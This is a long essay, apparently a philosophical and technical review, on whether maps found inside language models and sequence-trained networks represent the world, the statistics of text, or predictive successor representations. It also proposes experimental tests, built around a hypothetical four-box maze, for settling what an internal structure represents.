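The experiment supports the view that the map comes from text. Karkada and colleagues used only word counts, and the circle they found also appeared in a language model. But they explain the circle by the time of year. People write about skiing and December together because snow falls in winter, and the circle survives because the seasons affect so many words at once. Vectors that capture this common cause contain more general information than a list of which months appear together.

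The equations, however, require only that t is the time of year a passage is about. An invented winter in a novel would affect the counts just as a real one would. A seasonal word's position also depends on who is writing. If Australians had written most of Wikipedia, "beach" would be closer to "December", even though the Earth's orbit would be the same. The months would still be in the same order. The seasons affect what people do, which affects what they write, and the vectors correlate with all of these.

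Finding more signals of time and place in language models does not help to decide whether the models map the world or the statistics of text. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used commercial models that turn a whole text into a vector. They subtracted the vectors of late texts from those of early ones to get a time axis, then ranked other texts along it. They recovered meaningful chronological and spatial order without training a probe, which they regard as evidence that the vectors reflect the real world. But speeches from 1990 and 2015 also differ in vocabulary, so a model of text alone should put them roughly in order too.

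The same problem arises for arguments that rely on information alone. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats the success of probes as compelling evidence that language models carry information about the world, which some theories require for representation. That is correct, but Barenholtz's fixed word vectors also carry such information. If carrying it were enough to make something a map of the world, a table of word associations would be one too.

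### What the network is supposed to get right

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies conditions like Shea's to the choice between world and text. The network's later processing must respond to the relevant relations, and the match must explain why the network succeeds at its task. Williams thinks the main danger is that the match is only a by-product. For example, a network might rely on how people use colour words, and match the real similarities between colours only because that usage reflects them.

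Some evidence supports the first condition. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that, when language models named the capital of Poland, certain layers added a vector that changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts turned "China" into "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but the models seemed to use a relation between vectors.

The second condition depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. A language model still answers "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw". As with the secretly locked door, one candidate target changes while the other stays the same.

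Williams determines a language model's task from how it was trained. Pretraining, the first stage, adjusts the network to make the actual next token more probable. This rewards predicting a false sentence that people often write as much as predicting a true one. Many models then go through fine-tuning, in which people rate answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Since false answers tend to get lower ratings, Williams thinks a fine-tuned model can acquire the task of answering truthfully.

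A language model that has only been pretrained might still map the world, because such a map could help it predict text. To continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, for example, a model might start from the true capitals and then alter them. Williams proposes a test for cases where the facts differ from the co-occurrence statistics. "Sydney" probably occurs with "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does, although Canberra is the capital. An experimenter could shift the network's activity towards either the real relations between countries and capitals or the co-occurrences, and see which change improves its predictions more.

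Chen and colleagues carried out part of such a test in 2023. They pushed the activity of two language models away from the correct coordinates for a city, and the models became worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activity towards the correct coordinates helped only slightly. This is evidence that the models used what the probes had found. But they didn't try pushing the activity towards the word statistics for comparison. Williams adds that they scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models had only learned to predict text.

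The example of Sydney also shows that "the statistics of text" can mean different things. "Sydney" may appear near "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does, but "Canberra" is more likely to follow the words "The capital of Australia is". Both are facts about text. If the text reading includes every regularity in what people write, no success at prediction could count against it. It becomes testable only when its defenders name particular statistics, such as the pair counts in C.

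### The case for text and human beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, uses teleosemantics, a family of theories in which what a state represents depends on what past selection favoured it for. The paper concludes that the features of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics in text, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. In Williams's example, a rater who hasn't heard about Kraków would mark "Warsaw" as correct, so the training rewards agreement with the rater. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, similarly argues that a language model borrows its connection to the world from human raters.

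The best reply to the claim about pretraining is that selection for a result can also favour the means of achieving it. Hearts help animals survive, but their function is to pump blood. If tracking a feature of the world reliably improves a model's predictions, training could favour an internal state because it tracks that feature. How strong this reply is depends on whether the feature explains the improvement better than the word counts do. For coordinates, the success of fixed word vectors makes the counts a strong competing explanation.

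A model's representations aren't automatically about the people who correct it during fine-tuning. A pupil who learns the capital of Poland from a teacher has knowledge about Poland, even though the teacher marks answers according to the teacher's own beliefs. The comparison isn't perfect, because the pupil may later check a map or visit Warsaw. Some training also doesn't depend on human opinion, for instance when a program runs the code that a model has written and rewards the model if the code works.

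### The case for the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière give the most developed argument that a model trained only on text can represent the world. They require that the model's states carry information about something in the world and that they were selected for carrying it.

They think the first condition is easy to meet, because people who live in the world wrote the text. The connection is indirect, but so are many of ours. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) makes the same comparison and locates the difficulty in the second condition.

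Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning to meet that condition. If developers reward accurate answers, states that help to produce them persist because they carry information about the world. This is a good argument for states that fine-tuning creates or strengthens, but it less clearly covers the map of coordinates, which is already present after pretraining. The map would have gained a new function only if fine-tuning kept it because it helped to produce accurate answers, and fine-tuning may simply have left it unchanged.

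Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about their argument from pretraining alone. In a blog post published after the paper's final version, they say it is most plausible in "formally constrained domains" such as board games. A model that learns to predict legal moves can benefit from tracking the board, because the position determines which moves are legal. Geography constrains sentences much less tightly, since a writer may mention Paris for its latitude, its fashion or a peace treaty.

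Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that what a model's states represent depends on the model's history. They accept that this rules out representation in an untrained model whose random initial weights happen to be identical to a trained model's weights. The untrained model would give the same answers and pass the same probes, but in their view its states would represent nothing. If they are right, researchers could not tell what a network's map is a map of from a complete description of the network alone, and would also need to know how it was trained.

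They also leave open whether a language model's representations correspond to human concepts at all. The direction in a model's activity that a probe labels "longitude" could be a mixture of position, spelling and national institutions that training favoured because it helps to predict text. Such a mixture could still represent something about the world, even though it isn't longitude.

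## Do networks trained on sequences form spatial maps or predictive ones?

Networks trained on artificial worlds have formed both spatial and predictive maps, often one after the other in the same network. Researchers built these worlds, so they can calculate what a map of the layout and a forecast of the next step should each look like. They cannot do this for the geographic coordinates in a language model, because nobody knows exactly what produced the text. But many of the experiments used aimless walks, which make a map of the layout hard to tell from a successor representation (SR).

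### The same grid, different paths

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small language model, on walks around four-by-four grids. Each walk was a line of text in which two-letter place names alternated with compass words, as in "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". The names changed with every walk, so the network had to work out each grid from the walk itself.

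One copy, the foraging model, learned to predict the next step of random walks. Another, the shortest-path model, read a tour that visited each of the 16 places once, followed by a start and a goal, and learned to give a shortest route between them. The researchers then trained this second model further, using random walks in place of the tours.

By the seventh layer of the foraging model, the two directions in which its activity varied most lined up with the grid's x and y axes. At the eighth layer, a linear probe predicted a place's coordinates with an R² of 0.93. The shortest-path models had no such axes. The original model's activity was nearly the same for places that mirrored each other across the middle of the grid, and the retrained model's activity formed a noisy grid that collapsed into columns by the last layer.

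Baumgartner and colleagues also tested whether the foraging model still needed the compass words once it had formed these axes. They erased the activity at all the earlier compass words while the model completed loops of 4 to 12 steps. Erasing it in the early layers reduced accuracy to almost zero, but erasing it in the eighth layer or later made no difference. The shortest-path models showed no such sudden change and kept relying on the compass words.

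This resembles the SR's dependence on policy, because the networks were trained on different paths through the same grid. But a rat that habitually runs clockwise still has an SR, skewed by the habit, whereas the shortest-path models seem to have no orderly map at all. The paths may have affected how well each network learned a map, whatever the map represents.

The models also differed in what they were trained to predict, which was every step of the walk for the foraging model but only the final route for the shortest-path models. Retraining on random walks did not produce the axes, so what a network has to predict may matter at least as much as the paths it reads. The compass words also made the layout easy to find, because adding up the moves north, south, east and west gives the coordinates.

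Being able to decode coordinates from a network does not rule out an SR. For a random walker that stays put whenever a move would take it off the grid, the SR's slowest-varying non-constant eigenvector has the values 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92 across the four columns. A probe that used only this eigenvector would recover the column with an R² of 0.995. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish between layout, path length and long-range expected visits.

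The foraging model's earlier layers represented a place's position, and its last two layers represented the moves possible from it. In the last two layers, the four central places merged into one cluster, while the four corners stayed apart. The central places have different positions but the same four exits, whereas each corner has a different pair of exits.

### Changing only the paths

Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, kept the training task the same and varied only how a simulated agent behaved. The agent moved through a branching maze of 127 locations with water at one dead end. Before each move, a network predicted where the move would lead and whether there would be water. When exploring, the agent chose moves whose outcomes would most reduce the network's uncertainty. When seeking water, it headed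 for places where the network predicted water. The researchers varied how often the agent switched from exploring to seeking water.

When agents explored more, their networks' activity was more orderly: it changed more steadily with depth in the maze and differed more between inward and outward moves. Shilova and colleagues then trained the same network on the recorded routes of mice in a maze of this shape. Routes that spread more widely through the maze again produced more orderly activity. The mice's brain activity was not recorded, so this result concerns what a network can learn from the routes.

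This is better evidence that paths shape a map, but it does not favour the SR. The network predicted the result of a given move, and turning left at a given junction leads to the same place whatever the agent's habits. Two networks that had learned the maze perfectly would therefore make the same predictions, even if their agents had different habits and so different SRs. The water-seeking agents' networks also predicted the next location less accurately, so their less orderly activity probably reflects gaps in the agents' experience. Depth in this maze is both a distance from the entrance and a number of moves, so the result cannot separate path length from order of travel.

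*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes an experiment that separates position from prediction more cleanly. Small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to predict the rest of a 20-move walk on a square lattice from its first few moves. In one version the walker had to finish where it started. In another it finished at either of two points, and in a third it had to avoid obstacles. All three versions used the same lattice but gave the walker's moves different probabilities.

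In the version that returns to the start, let u = x + y and v = x − y, and let τ be the number of moves left. Every move changes u by Δu and v by Δv, each of which is either 1 or −1. The probability of a move is

P = ¼(1 − Δu·u/τ)(1 − Δv·v/τ)

A walker four squares to the right of the start with 12 moves left goes left with probability 0.44, up or down with probability 0.22 each, and right with probability 0.11. A walker five squares to the right with 15 moves left has exactly the same probabilities. A network that kept only what it needed to predict the next move could represent the two walkers identically, but a network with a map of the lattice would have to represent them differently because they are on different squares.

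The transformers kept information about position. After an early attention step, which gathers information from earlier tokens, probes could read the walker's average displacement per move and the number of moves so far, which together give its position. The next-move probabilities were not yet clearly readable. The arrangement of the activity was nearly the same in all three versions, with a similarity of 0.95 to 0.97, where 1 means identical. Later layers converted this activity into each version's next-move probabilities.

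This is strong evidence for a spatial map inside a network trained to predict, because changing the walker's policy hardly affected the early stage. But the early stage could also be a summary of the past. The average displacement is the average of the moves so far, which attention can easily compute, and a walker's position is the sum of its past moves. The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish a spatial map from a summary of past moves. Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a running memory, predicted equally well without a separate stage for position, so accurate prediction does not require one.

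### Graphs learned within a prompt

A trained language model can also pick up the structure of a new world from its prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, randomly assigned everyday words such as "apple" and "sand" to the squares of a grid. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of the words in the order a random walk visited them, without any compass words. As the list grew, the model's average activity for each word formed a grid-like pattern, and the model became better at predicting a neighbouring word.

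Park and colleagues used a prompt that arranged the days of the week around a ring in a new order. The usual weekly ring remained the strongest pattern in the model's activity, and the new ring appeared in the next two principal components, so the prompt had added a second map without removing the first.

They suggest that the model reduces a quantity called Dirichlet energy, which is the sum of squared distances between the activity for neighbouring words:

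E = Σ A(i,j)·|hᵢ − hⱼ|²

Here A(i,j) is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and hᵢ is the average activity for word i. If something stops all the words from collapsing onto one point, the lowest-energy arrangements are the waves that vary most slowly across the graph. For a random walk on a ring, these waves are also the non-constant eigenvectors of the SR with the largest eigenvalues, and on a grid they are very similar to those eigenvectors. The pattern therefore fits the layout, the path lengths and the SR about equally well.

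The model's grid was stretched in the middle, and the slow waves have the same distortion. The four values given earlier are 0.54 apart at the edges and 0.77 apart in the middle. Park and colleagues attribute the stretching to the walk's more frequent visits to the central squares, but it would appear even if the walk visited every square equally often, so it doesn't favour visits over layout.

To test whether the model used the pattern, Park and colleagues moved the activity for the current word to another word's position in the two strongest components. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the change. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) tried a similar replacement in Gemma 2 2B, using a method that splits activity into a part predictable from the earlier text and a remainder. Replacing the predictable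 part changed the predictions as expected from the graph for four of the nine words. Because this part summarises the earlier text and doesn't forecast what comes next, even success on all nine words would not have favoured the SR.

### A map or a by-product?

A simpler mechanism may explain both the predictions and the grid. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* points out that the model only has to look up which words followed which earlier in the list. If "bird" followed "apple" before, it is a valid prediction when "apple" appears again. Transformers are known to do this with two kinds of attention heads, small units that copy information between tokens. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to the current one, and induction heads use that information to find the word that followed the current word last time.

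Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads reduced accuracy from about 90% to 40% but left the grid visible. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced accuracy to about 30% and also disrupted the grid. Switching off 32 random heads had little effect. In a simulation, giving each word a random vector and adding the average of its neighbours' vectors was enough to produce a grid. In a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour, so the grid could be a by-product of copying from it.

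If copying produces the map, the map reflects past words rather than expected future visits. A random walk through a symmetrical graph can't distinguish these explanations, because the words that can precede a given word are also the ones that can follow it. A walk around a one-way ring could, because copying would mix each word with the one before it, whereas a successor representation would mix it with the ones after it.

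The by-product explanation seems incomplete, however. jackransome's *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* reports that removing the part of Llama's activity that contained the grid lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing an equally large random part had no effect. This suggests that the model uses that part of its activity, but not necessarily the grid pattern in it. The same part also distinguishes one word from another, so removing it may have made the words harder to tell apart.

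A model that uses its map as a map should be able to apply it to a new task. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, gave four open-weight models a random walk over a grid of words, followed by examples that paired each word with the word two squares below it. The models then had to apply the rule to a new word. They were right only about 40% of the time on a four-by-four grid, which was one of their better results. When the prompt listed the words' coordinates instead of the walk, some models exceeded 75%, so those models could learn the rule.

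The models also often failed to continue a walk when a few formatting tokens separated it from their answer, even though the grid was just as clear in their activity. Lepori and colleagues call such representations largely "inert". Frontier reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, did better with the rules but were still unreliable. A system has a structural representation only if it uses the match, so the grid in the open models often does not qualify as a map of either space or the future.

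### Looking for the SR in a language model

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, compared a model's activity with the SR directly. They gave Llama 3 70B random walks through a graph of 15 items in three tightly connected groups. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses each activity vector as a combination of a few features from a learned list. The best-matching feature correlated with the SR at 0.62, compared with 0.49 for the transition matrix T. Another feature correlated at 0.60 with the error that temporal difference learning uses to update the SR. The highest correlation with surprise, meaning how improbable the latest step was under T, was 0.18.

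Switching off the feature that best matched the learning error reduced the accuracy of next-item predictions from 24.3% to 18.9%. This drop is larger than it looks, because each item had about four possible successors, so even a perfect predictor would be right only about a quarter of the time. Switching the feature off also weakened the later match with the SR.

These results make T alone an unlikely target, but they are less decisive about the SR. Once a model has learned this graph, every step has a probability of about a quarter, so surprise barely varies and could hardly correlate with anything. Repeated copying from neighbours could also produce an SR-like pattern without temporal difference learning. If each of two layers adds a fraction a of the neighbours' average, the result is

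(I + aT)² = I + 2aT + a²T²

These are the first terms of the SR's series, with different weights. Demircan and colleagues separated the SR from one-step transitions but did not test it against path length. There was no physical layout to compare, so the results are not evidence for prediction over space where both are available.

### An observer's beliefs

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, propose that a network's internal map represents belief states, rather than a layout or a count of future visits. They trained their networks on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer, who cannot see the current state, assigns to the possible states and updates after every token.

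One of their examples is a process that repeats a cycle of three tokens: 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 0 and then 1 knows that the random token comes next. An observer who sees 1 and then 0 knows that a fixed token comes next, but it is equally likely to be the 0 or the 1. Both observers give a 50% chance that the next token is 1. But the first knows that the token after that will be 0, while the second gives it a 75% chance of being 1. A network that stored only next-token probabilities could not distinguish these two cases.

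For one process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Shai and colleagues found the same fractal in the final layer of a network trained on that process. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input, so their method had not simply imposed the shape.

A process with 36 belief states, many of them with the same next-token probabilities, provided a better test. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token probabilities with an R² of only 0.31. The belief states could be read only from all the layers combined, not from the final layer alone. As in the foraging model, distinctions not needed to predict the next token could disappear near the output. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures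 in transformer representations* (2025) reports that networks trained on the three-state process have a fractal in an intermediate layer that does not match the belief states.

Shai and colleagues distinguished belief states from next-token predictions, but not from predictions of the whole future. A belief state determines the probability of every possible continuation, so they can also describe the network's activity as a forecast.

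It is also unclear whether the map's target is the beliefs themselves or the hidden state they are about. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain is about the weather, not the forecaster. Similarly, the network's probabilities may be how it represents the hidden state. The two descriptions differ when the evidence is misleading. If an unusual run of tokens makes the wrong hidden state look 90% likely, a network that assigns it 90% is inaccurate about the process but correct about what an ideal observer should believe.

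### Counting towards a line break

In the 2025 paper *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text of a fixed width. They found features that each respond to a certain range of character counts since the last line break, and compared these features to place cells.

If all lines have the same width, we can't tell whether a feature tracks the length so far or the distance to the expected break. In lines of 80 characters, a feature that peaks after 60 characters also peaks 20 characters before the end. If the lines are 100 characters long, a feature that tracks length so far should still peak after 60, while one that tracks distance to the break should peak after 80.

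Gurnee and colleagues found that the model first adds up the lengths of the tokens to get a character count, which attention heads then use to estimate the distance to the end of the line. The features that resemble place cells therefore track the length so far. The estimated distance alone does not predict the line break, because the break also depends on the length of the next word. With five characters left, a three-letter word still fits on the line but an eight-letter word does not.

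## When can tests on a network settle its target?

Tests on a network can settle which variable an internal structure follows if researchers find a condition in which the rival variables differ. They can also show whether the rest of the network uses the structure. Explaining what makes the structure a representation of that variable also requires a theory of content, which explains what makes an internal state about one thing and not another. We can base these tests on the locked-door experiment on rats and work through them with an imaginary network in the same maze.

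### A network in the four boxes

Suppose a researcher trains a small transformer on written walks through the four boxes. Box names alternate with compass words, as in "box 1, south, box 4", and a push on a locked door is written as "box 1, east, box 1". The network learns to predict each next word and to answer two kinds of question. The first is how many box widths apart two boxes are, which depends only on the layout. The second is where the walker will be at the first heads if it tosses a coin before every further move. The chance of each box is then half its entry in the successor representation (SR) with g = 0.5, so the answer depends on expected visits. Both a map of the layout and a map of expected visits would therefore be useful to this network.

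Straight-line distance and the SR are the obvious candidates for the four-box network's target, and path length is a third. A network trained on random walks through Manhattan suggests a fourth, which is the set of legal moves from each place. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, sorted the 4,516 intersections into 104 groups by which moves were legal there. For 91% of the intersections, the network's activity was more like the average for their own group than for any other. Intersections close together on the map also had more similar activity, but this effect was weaker. The four-box network might therefore arrange the boxes by their exits.

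The table shows the distances from box 1 to box 2 and from box 1 to box 3, in that order, under each rival. In the last column every door is open, but when the walker leaves box 1 or box 2, it uses the door between them only one time in ten.

| Possible target | All doors open | Door 1–2 locked | Door 1–2 rarely used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, in box widths | 1, 1.41 | 1, 1.41 | 1, 1.41 |
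| Shortest path, in doors | 1, 2 | 3, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Distance between SR rows | 1.20, 1.41 | 2.06, 1.77 | 1.57, 1.50 |
| Exits that one box has and the other lacks | 2, 4 | 0, 3 | 2, 4 |

In similarity analysis, a common test, researchers check whether pairs of boxes that are further apart under a candidate also have less similar activity. With all the doors open, every candidate in the table places the four neighbouring pairs equally far apart and the two diagonal pairs further apart. The rank correlation with the network's activity must therefore be the same for all four candidates, whatever the network has learned, and longer walks or more networks would not help tell them apart. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of whether language models represent a choice before making it, makes the same point about an experiment in which a simpler rule could fully reproduce the variable of interest.

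Locking the door between boxes 1 and 2 reverses the order of boxes 2 and 3 in the SR. The walker can now expect fewer visits to box 2 than to box 3 (0.04 against 0.11), though box 2 is still physically nearer to box 1. Over all six pairs, the rank correlation between straight-line distance and the SR falls from 1 to 0.43. The correlation between path length and the SR is still 0.95, so the locked door hardly distinguishes path length from the SR. The rarely used door does distinguish them, because it reverses the order in the SR without changing the shortest paths.

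A test separates two possible targets better if they rank distances in opposite orders than if they are only less closely correlated. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares distances inside networks that guide simulated agents to goals. In an open room, path length and straight-line distance fitted one method's networks equally well, with correlations that differed by less than 0.001. In a U-shaped maze, path length fitted better, but the correlations were still close, at 0.756 for path length and 0.690 for straight-line distance, because places that are far apart along a U are mostly far apart in a straight line too.

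To hold everything else fixed, the researcher can train one network with all the doors open, copy it, and give each copy the same amount of further training in a different condition. One copy should stay in the open maze to show whether the arrangement changes with practice alone. Unlike the locked door, the rarely used door changes how often a long random walk visits each box, and the walker spends nearly twice as long in boxes 3 and 4 as in boxes 1 and 2. But if the activity reflected how common a box is, the activity for boxes 1 and 2 would become more alike, whereas the SR predicts that it becomes less alike.

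### Reading the results

Suppose the copy trained with the locked door still has more similar activity for boxes 1 and 2 than for boxes 1 and 3. The researcher should first check that it has learned about the lock by seeing whether it continues "box 1, east" with "box 1". If it hasn't, the test is uninformative. If it has, the arrangement follows neither the SR nor path length, and the information about the lock must be somewhere else in the network. Duvelle and colleagues found something similar in rats, which avoided the locked doors although their place fields didn't move. If the activity for boxes 1 and 2 has instead become more similar than it was before, the arrangement probably follows exits, because the lock leaves each of those boxes with only a south door.

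A partial change is harder to interpret. Boxes 1 and 2 might move apart and still be closer than boxes 1 and 3. A short-sighted SR is not the explanation, since the SR reverses the order in the locked maze for any discount factor above zero. The network may simply not have finished learning, in which case more training should complete the reversal. Or the layer may contain two structures. If one part of the activity matches the layout and another matches the SR, their squared distances add up. With a weight of w on the SR part and 1 − w on the layout part, the order reverses only when

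4.24w + (1 − w) > 3.12w + 2(1 − w)

which requires w to be above 0.47. A layer could therefore contain a complete SR without showing the reversal, and the researcher would have to find the two parts and test them separately.

Tests on different layers may also give different results. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* includes a version of the lattice with obstacles beside the starting square. A walker on that square can move only up or down, with the same odds as a walker two squares to the left or right, but the three walkers have different futures. As in the other versions, a probe could read the walker's position from the early layers, while activity near the output was closer to the next-move odds. If the four-box network had a layout in its third layer and an SR in its sixth, the researcher would have to treat them as two maps.

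### Testing for use

A structure can track one variable perfectly even if the rest of the network doesn't use that structure. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) gives a simple example of a layer with two parts, where the first contains a model of the world and later layers use only the second. To rule this out, the researcher has to change the structure and check whether the output changes.

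This test is informative about the target because it uses both questions. Suppose the researcher moves the activity for box 2 away from the activity for box 1. If the network now gives box 2 a lower chance of being the stopping place but still puts the boxes one width apart, later layers use the gap between the activities as a forecast. If only the answer about distance changes, they use it as a layout. A random change of the same size is a control, since any large enough disturbance will spoil some answers.

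Showing only that a change affects the output would be much weaker evidence. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. They give the example of a brain region in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing it disrupts the bird's song by upsetting circuits further along, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the region. Also, when researchers switch off some attention heads in a network, later components partly make up for the loss. Hu and colleagues recommend working out beforehand what should and should not change if the component has the proposed role.

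Beckmann and colleagues did this for the Manhattan network. They changed its encoded position to an intersection next to the goal and checked whether its next move would reach the goal from there. It did in at least one scene for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. They also found a separate signal for the direction of the goal. Without it, the network still chose legal moves but rarely reached distant goals. The two signals therefore have different roles, which the researchers could not have learned from the position signal alone.

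The network's behaviour had been a poor guide to these structures. Vafa and colleagues had earlier reconstructed a street map from the same network's routes, and the result was closer to a tangle. Beckmann and colleagues traced the illegal moves mainly to moments when the network's signal for its own position weakened and the signal for a wrong intersection dominated. The network encoded the streets well but sometimes misrepresented its position. A researcher who judged the four-box network only by its wrong answers might similarly underestimate its map.

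### Probes that can read either variable

As with the four-by-four grids, a linear probe can read the layout of the four boxes from a network that contains an exact SR and nothing else. If −1 stands for west and 1 for east, boxes 1 and 4 are at −1 and boxes 2 and 3 are at 1. In the open maze, a probe can give the four entries of a row the weights −1, 1, 1 and −1. For box 1 the result is −1.17 + 0.33 + 0.17 − 0.33 = −1, which is correct, and the probe is correct for the other boxes too. After the door is locked, a new probe with the weights −0.5, 0.5, 1 and −1 is also correct for all four boxes.

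The researcher can avoid this by keeping the old probe instead of training a new one, which would test only whether the coordinate can still be recovered. After the lock, the old weights still put box 1 at −1 if the activity follows the layout, but at −1.71 if it follows the SR, so the old probe tests whether the activity stayed the same.

Probes on language models have the same weakness in a less obvious form. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes that seemed to detect whether a sentence was true but did badly on negated sentences. They had probably learned something else that correlated with truth in their training examples. The paper replies that a successful probe still shows that the activity carries information about truth, if only indirectly. That is right, but both sides in a dispute about targets already expect indirect information, since each proposed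 target carries information about the other.

Measuring the rival variables together helps if they sometimes vary independently. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the usual probe by reconstructing a network's activity from several variables, so that researchers can control for correlated ones. The paper notes that this method is still observational and cannot show what the network uses. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how much correlation between concepts ordinary probes can handle. They generated sentences in which they varied, for example, how often positive sentiment appeared with scientific subject matter. Probes handled correlations up to about 0.5 and did worse above that. No method can separate two perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions, but in principle a couple of exceptions to the correlation are enough.

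The analysis tool may also favour one of the rival accounts. Many researchers use sparse autoencoders to break activity into features. Lubana and colleagues showed that the standard versions treat each moment in a text as independent of the others, yet in the language models they examined, the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variation in the current activity. A forecast changes slowly and depends on context, so these autoencoders may break it into fragments and make it seem absent.

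### Place cells in untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for interpreting neural networks have a similar problem, since many produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In one demonstration, a probe on such a network told positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance.

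In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) placed a simulated agent at 289 locations in a virtual room, facing 24 directions at each, and fed what it saw to object-recognition networks. The networks had never learned to navigate, and they saw single pictures in no particular order. Many of their units still met standard criteria for place cells, head-direction cells or border cells. Linear models could also estimate the agent's location from the networks' activity, including at locations the models had not been trained on. Both results held for networks with random weights.

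Luo and colleagues then removed the units that looked most like place cells. The location estimates were barely less accurate, and removing the same number of units at random had about the same effect. They conclude that such cells may be by-products of any complex system and have no special role in spatial cognition.

That conclusion goes too far. In comments published with *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, the journal's reviewers point out that most of the tuned units also depended on which way the agent was facing, unlike many real place cells, and that the examples shown were more weakly tuned. Place cells also persist in the dark, when these networks would have no useful visual input. Removing units tested how a linear model uses them to decode location, not how an animal uses them to navigate. Luo and colleagues answer that they offer a baseline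 for claims about cell types, not a model of the brain.

The result is a useful baseline. Views from neighbouring spots look alike, so even a random network will tend to respond to them alike, and some units will respond most strongly in one area of the floor. A unit that fires in one place is therefore weak evidence of a map of space. It is no better evidence of a predictive map, since a network with random weights that receives pictures out of order has learned nothing about what comes next.

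The four-box network needs the same comparison in every condition. A transformer's attention mixes each word with earlier ones, even before training. In the locked maze, the words before "box 1" include "box 4" more often than "box 2", so an untrained network might show part of the reversal just from this mixing. The researcher should run the whole analysis on copies with random weights and check whether the trained network shows a larger effect. Twenty copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21.

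### Other ways the tests can fail

Some possible targets never differ in any data the network could meet. Suppose the network had read only box names, with no compass words and no questions about distance. With the door between boxes 1 and 2 locked, its text would be just like text from a straight corridor of four rooms. It could not have learned that boxes 1 and 2 are neighbours, so finding that it treats them as far apart would not show whether it maps layouts when it can.

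The walker's habits can cause the same problem. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) shows mathematically, for a simple class of systems, that whether a network can learn the effects of actions depends on how much the actions vary within each situation. A walker that never pushes the door between boxes 1 and 2 produces the same text whether the door is locked or open. This is why the walker in the table's last column still pushes that door one time in ten.

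An intervention meant to tell two candidate targets apart may change both at once. *ICON decomposition* (2026) gives an example from a set of celebrity photographs, in which beards and neckties both appear almost only on men. The directions researchers found for beards and neckties in a network's activity nearly coincided, so pushing an image generator towards "necktie" also added facial hair such as moustaches. Mueller and colleagues found a similar effect in language models, even when the features looked well separated. On average, steering a feature changed its own concept less than it changed all the other concepts combined.

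In the open four-box maze, shifting box 2's activity away from box 1's could change both the distance answer and the forecast. The researcher could not tell whether both answers depend on one structure or the shift disturbed two. The locked maze is a better place to look for a shift that changes only one answer, because "further away" and "less expected" require different arrangements of the boxes' activity there.

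Finally, a variable may be available from more than one source. The network can learn where the walker is by reading the last box name or by adding up the compass words. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, built environments in which a network could get the same variable from a single image or from changes over time. Either source was enough on its own. When both were available, the networks relied on the image, even where losing the information from changes over time would have raised the training error more. A researcher therefore can't assume that a network uses the source that would be most useful to it, and has to block each source in the trained network to find out which one it uses.

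### Brains and networks as objects of study

Networks are much easier to test than brains. Duvelle and colleagues could sample only the place cells near their electrodes, but a researcher can record every unit of the four-box network at every word and set any unit to any value. No cells are missing from the record, and the researcher can change the arrangement of the activity without changing its overall amount, which was not done in the rats. However, the probes show that complete access is not enough to identify the right description of the activity.

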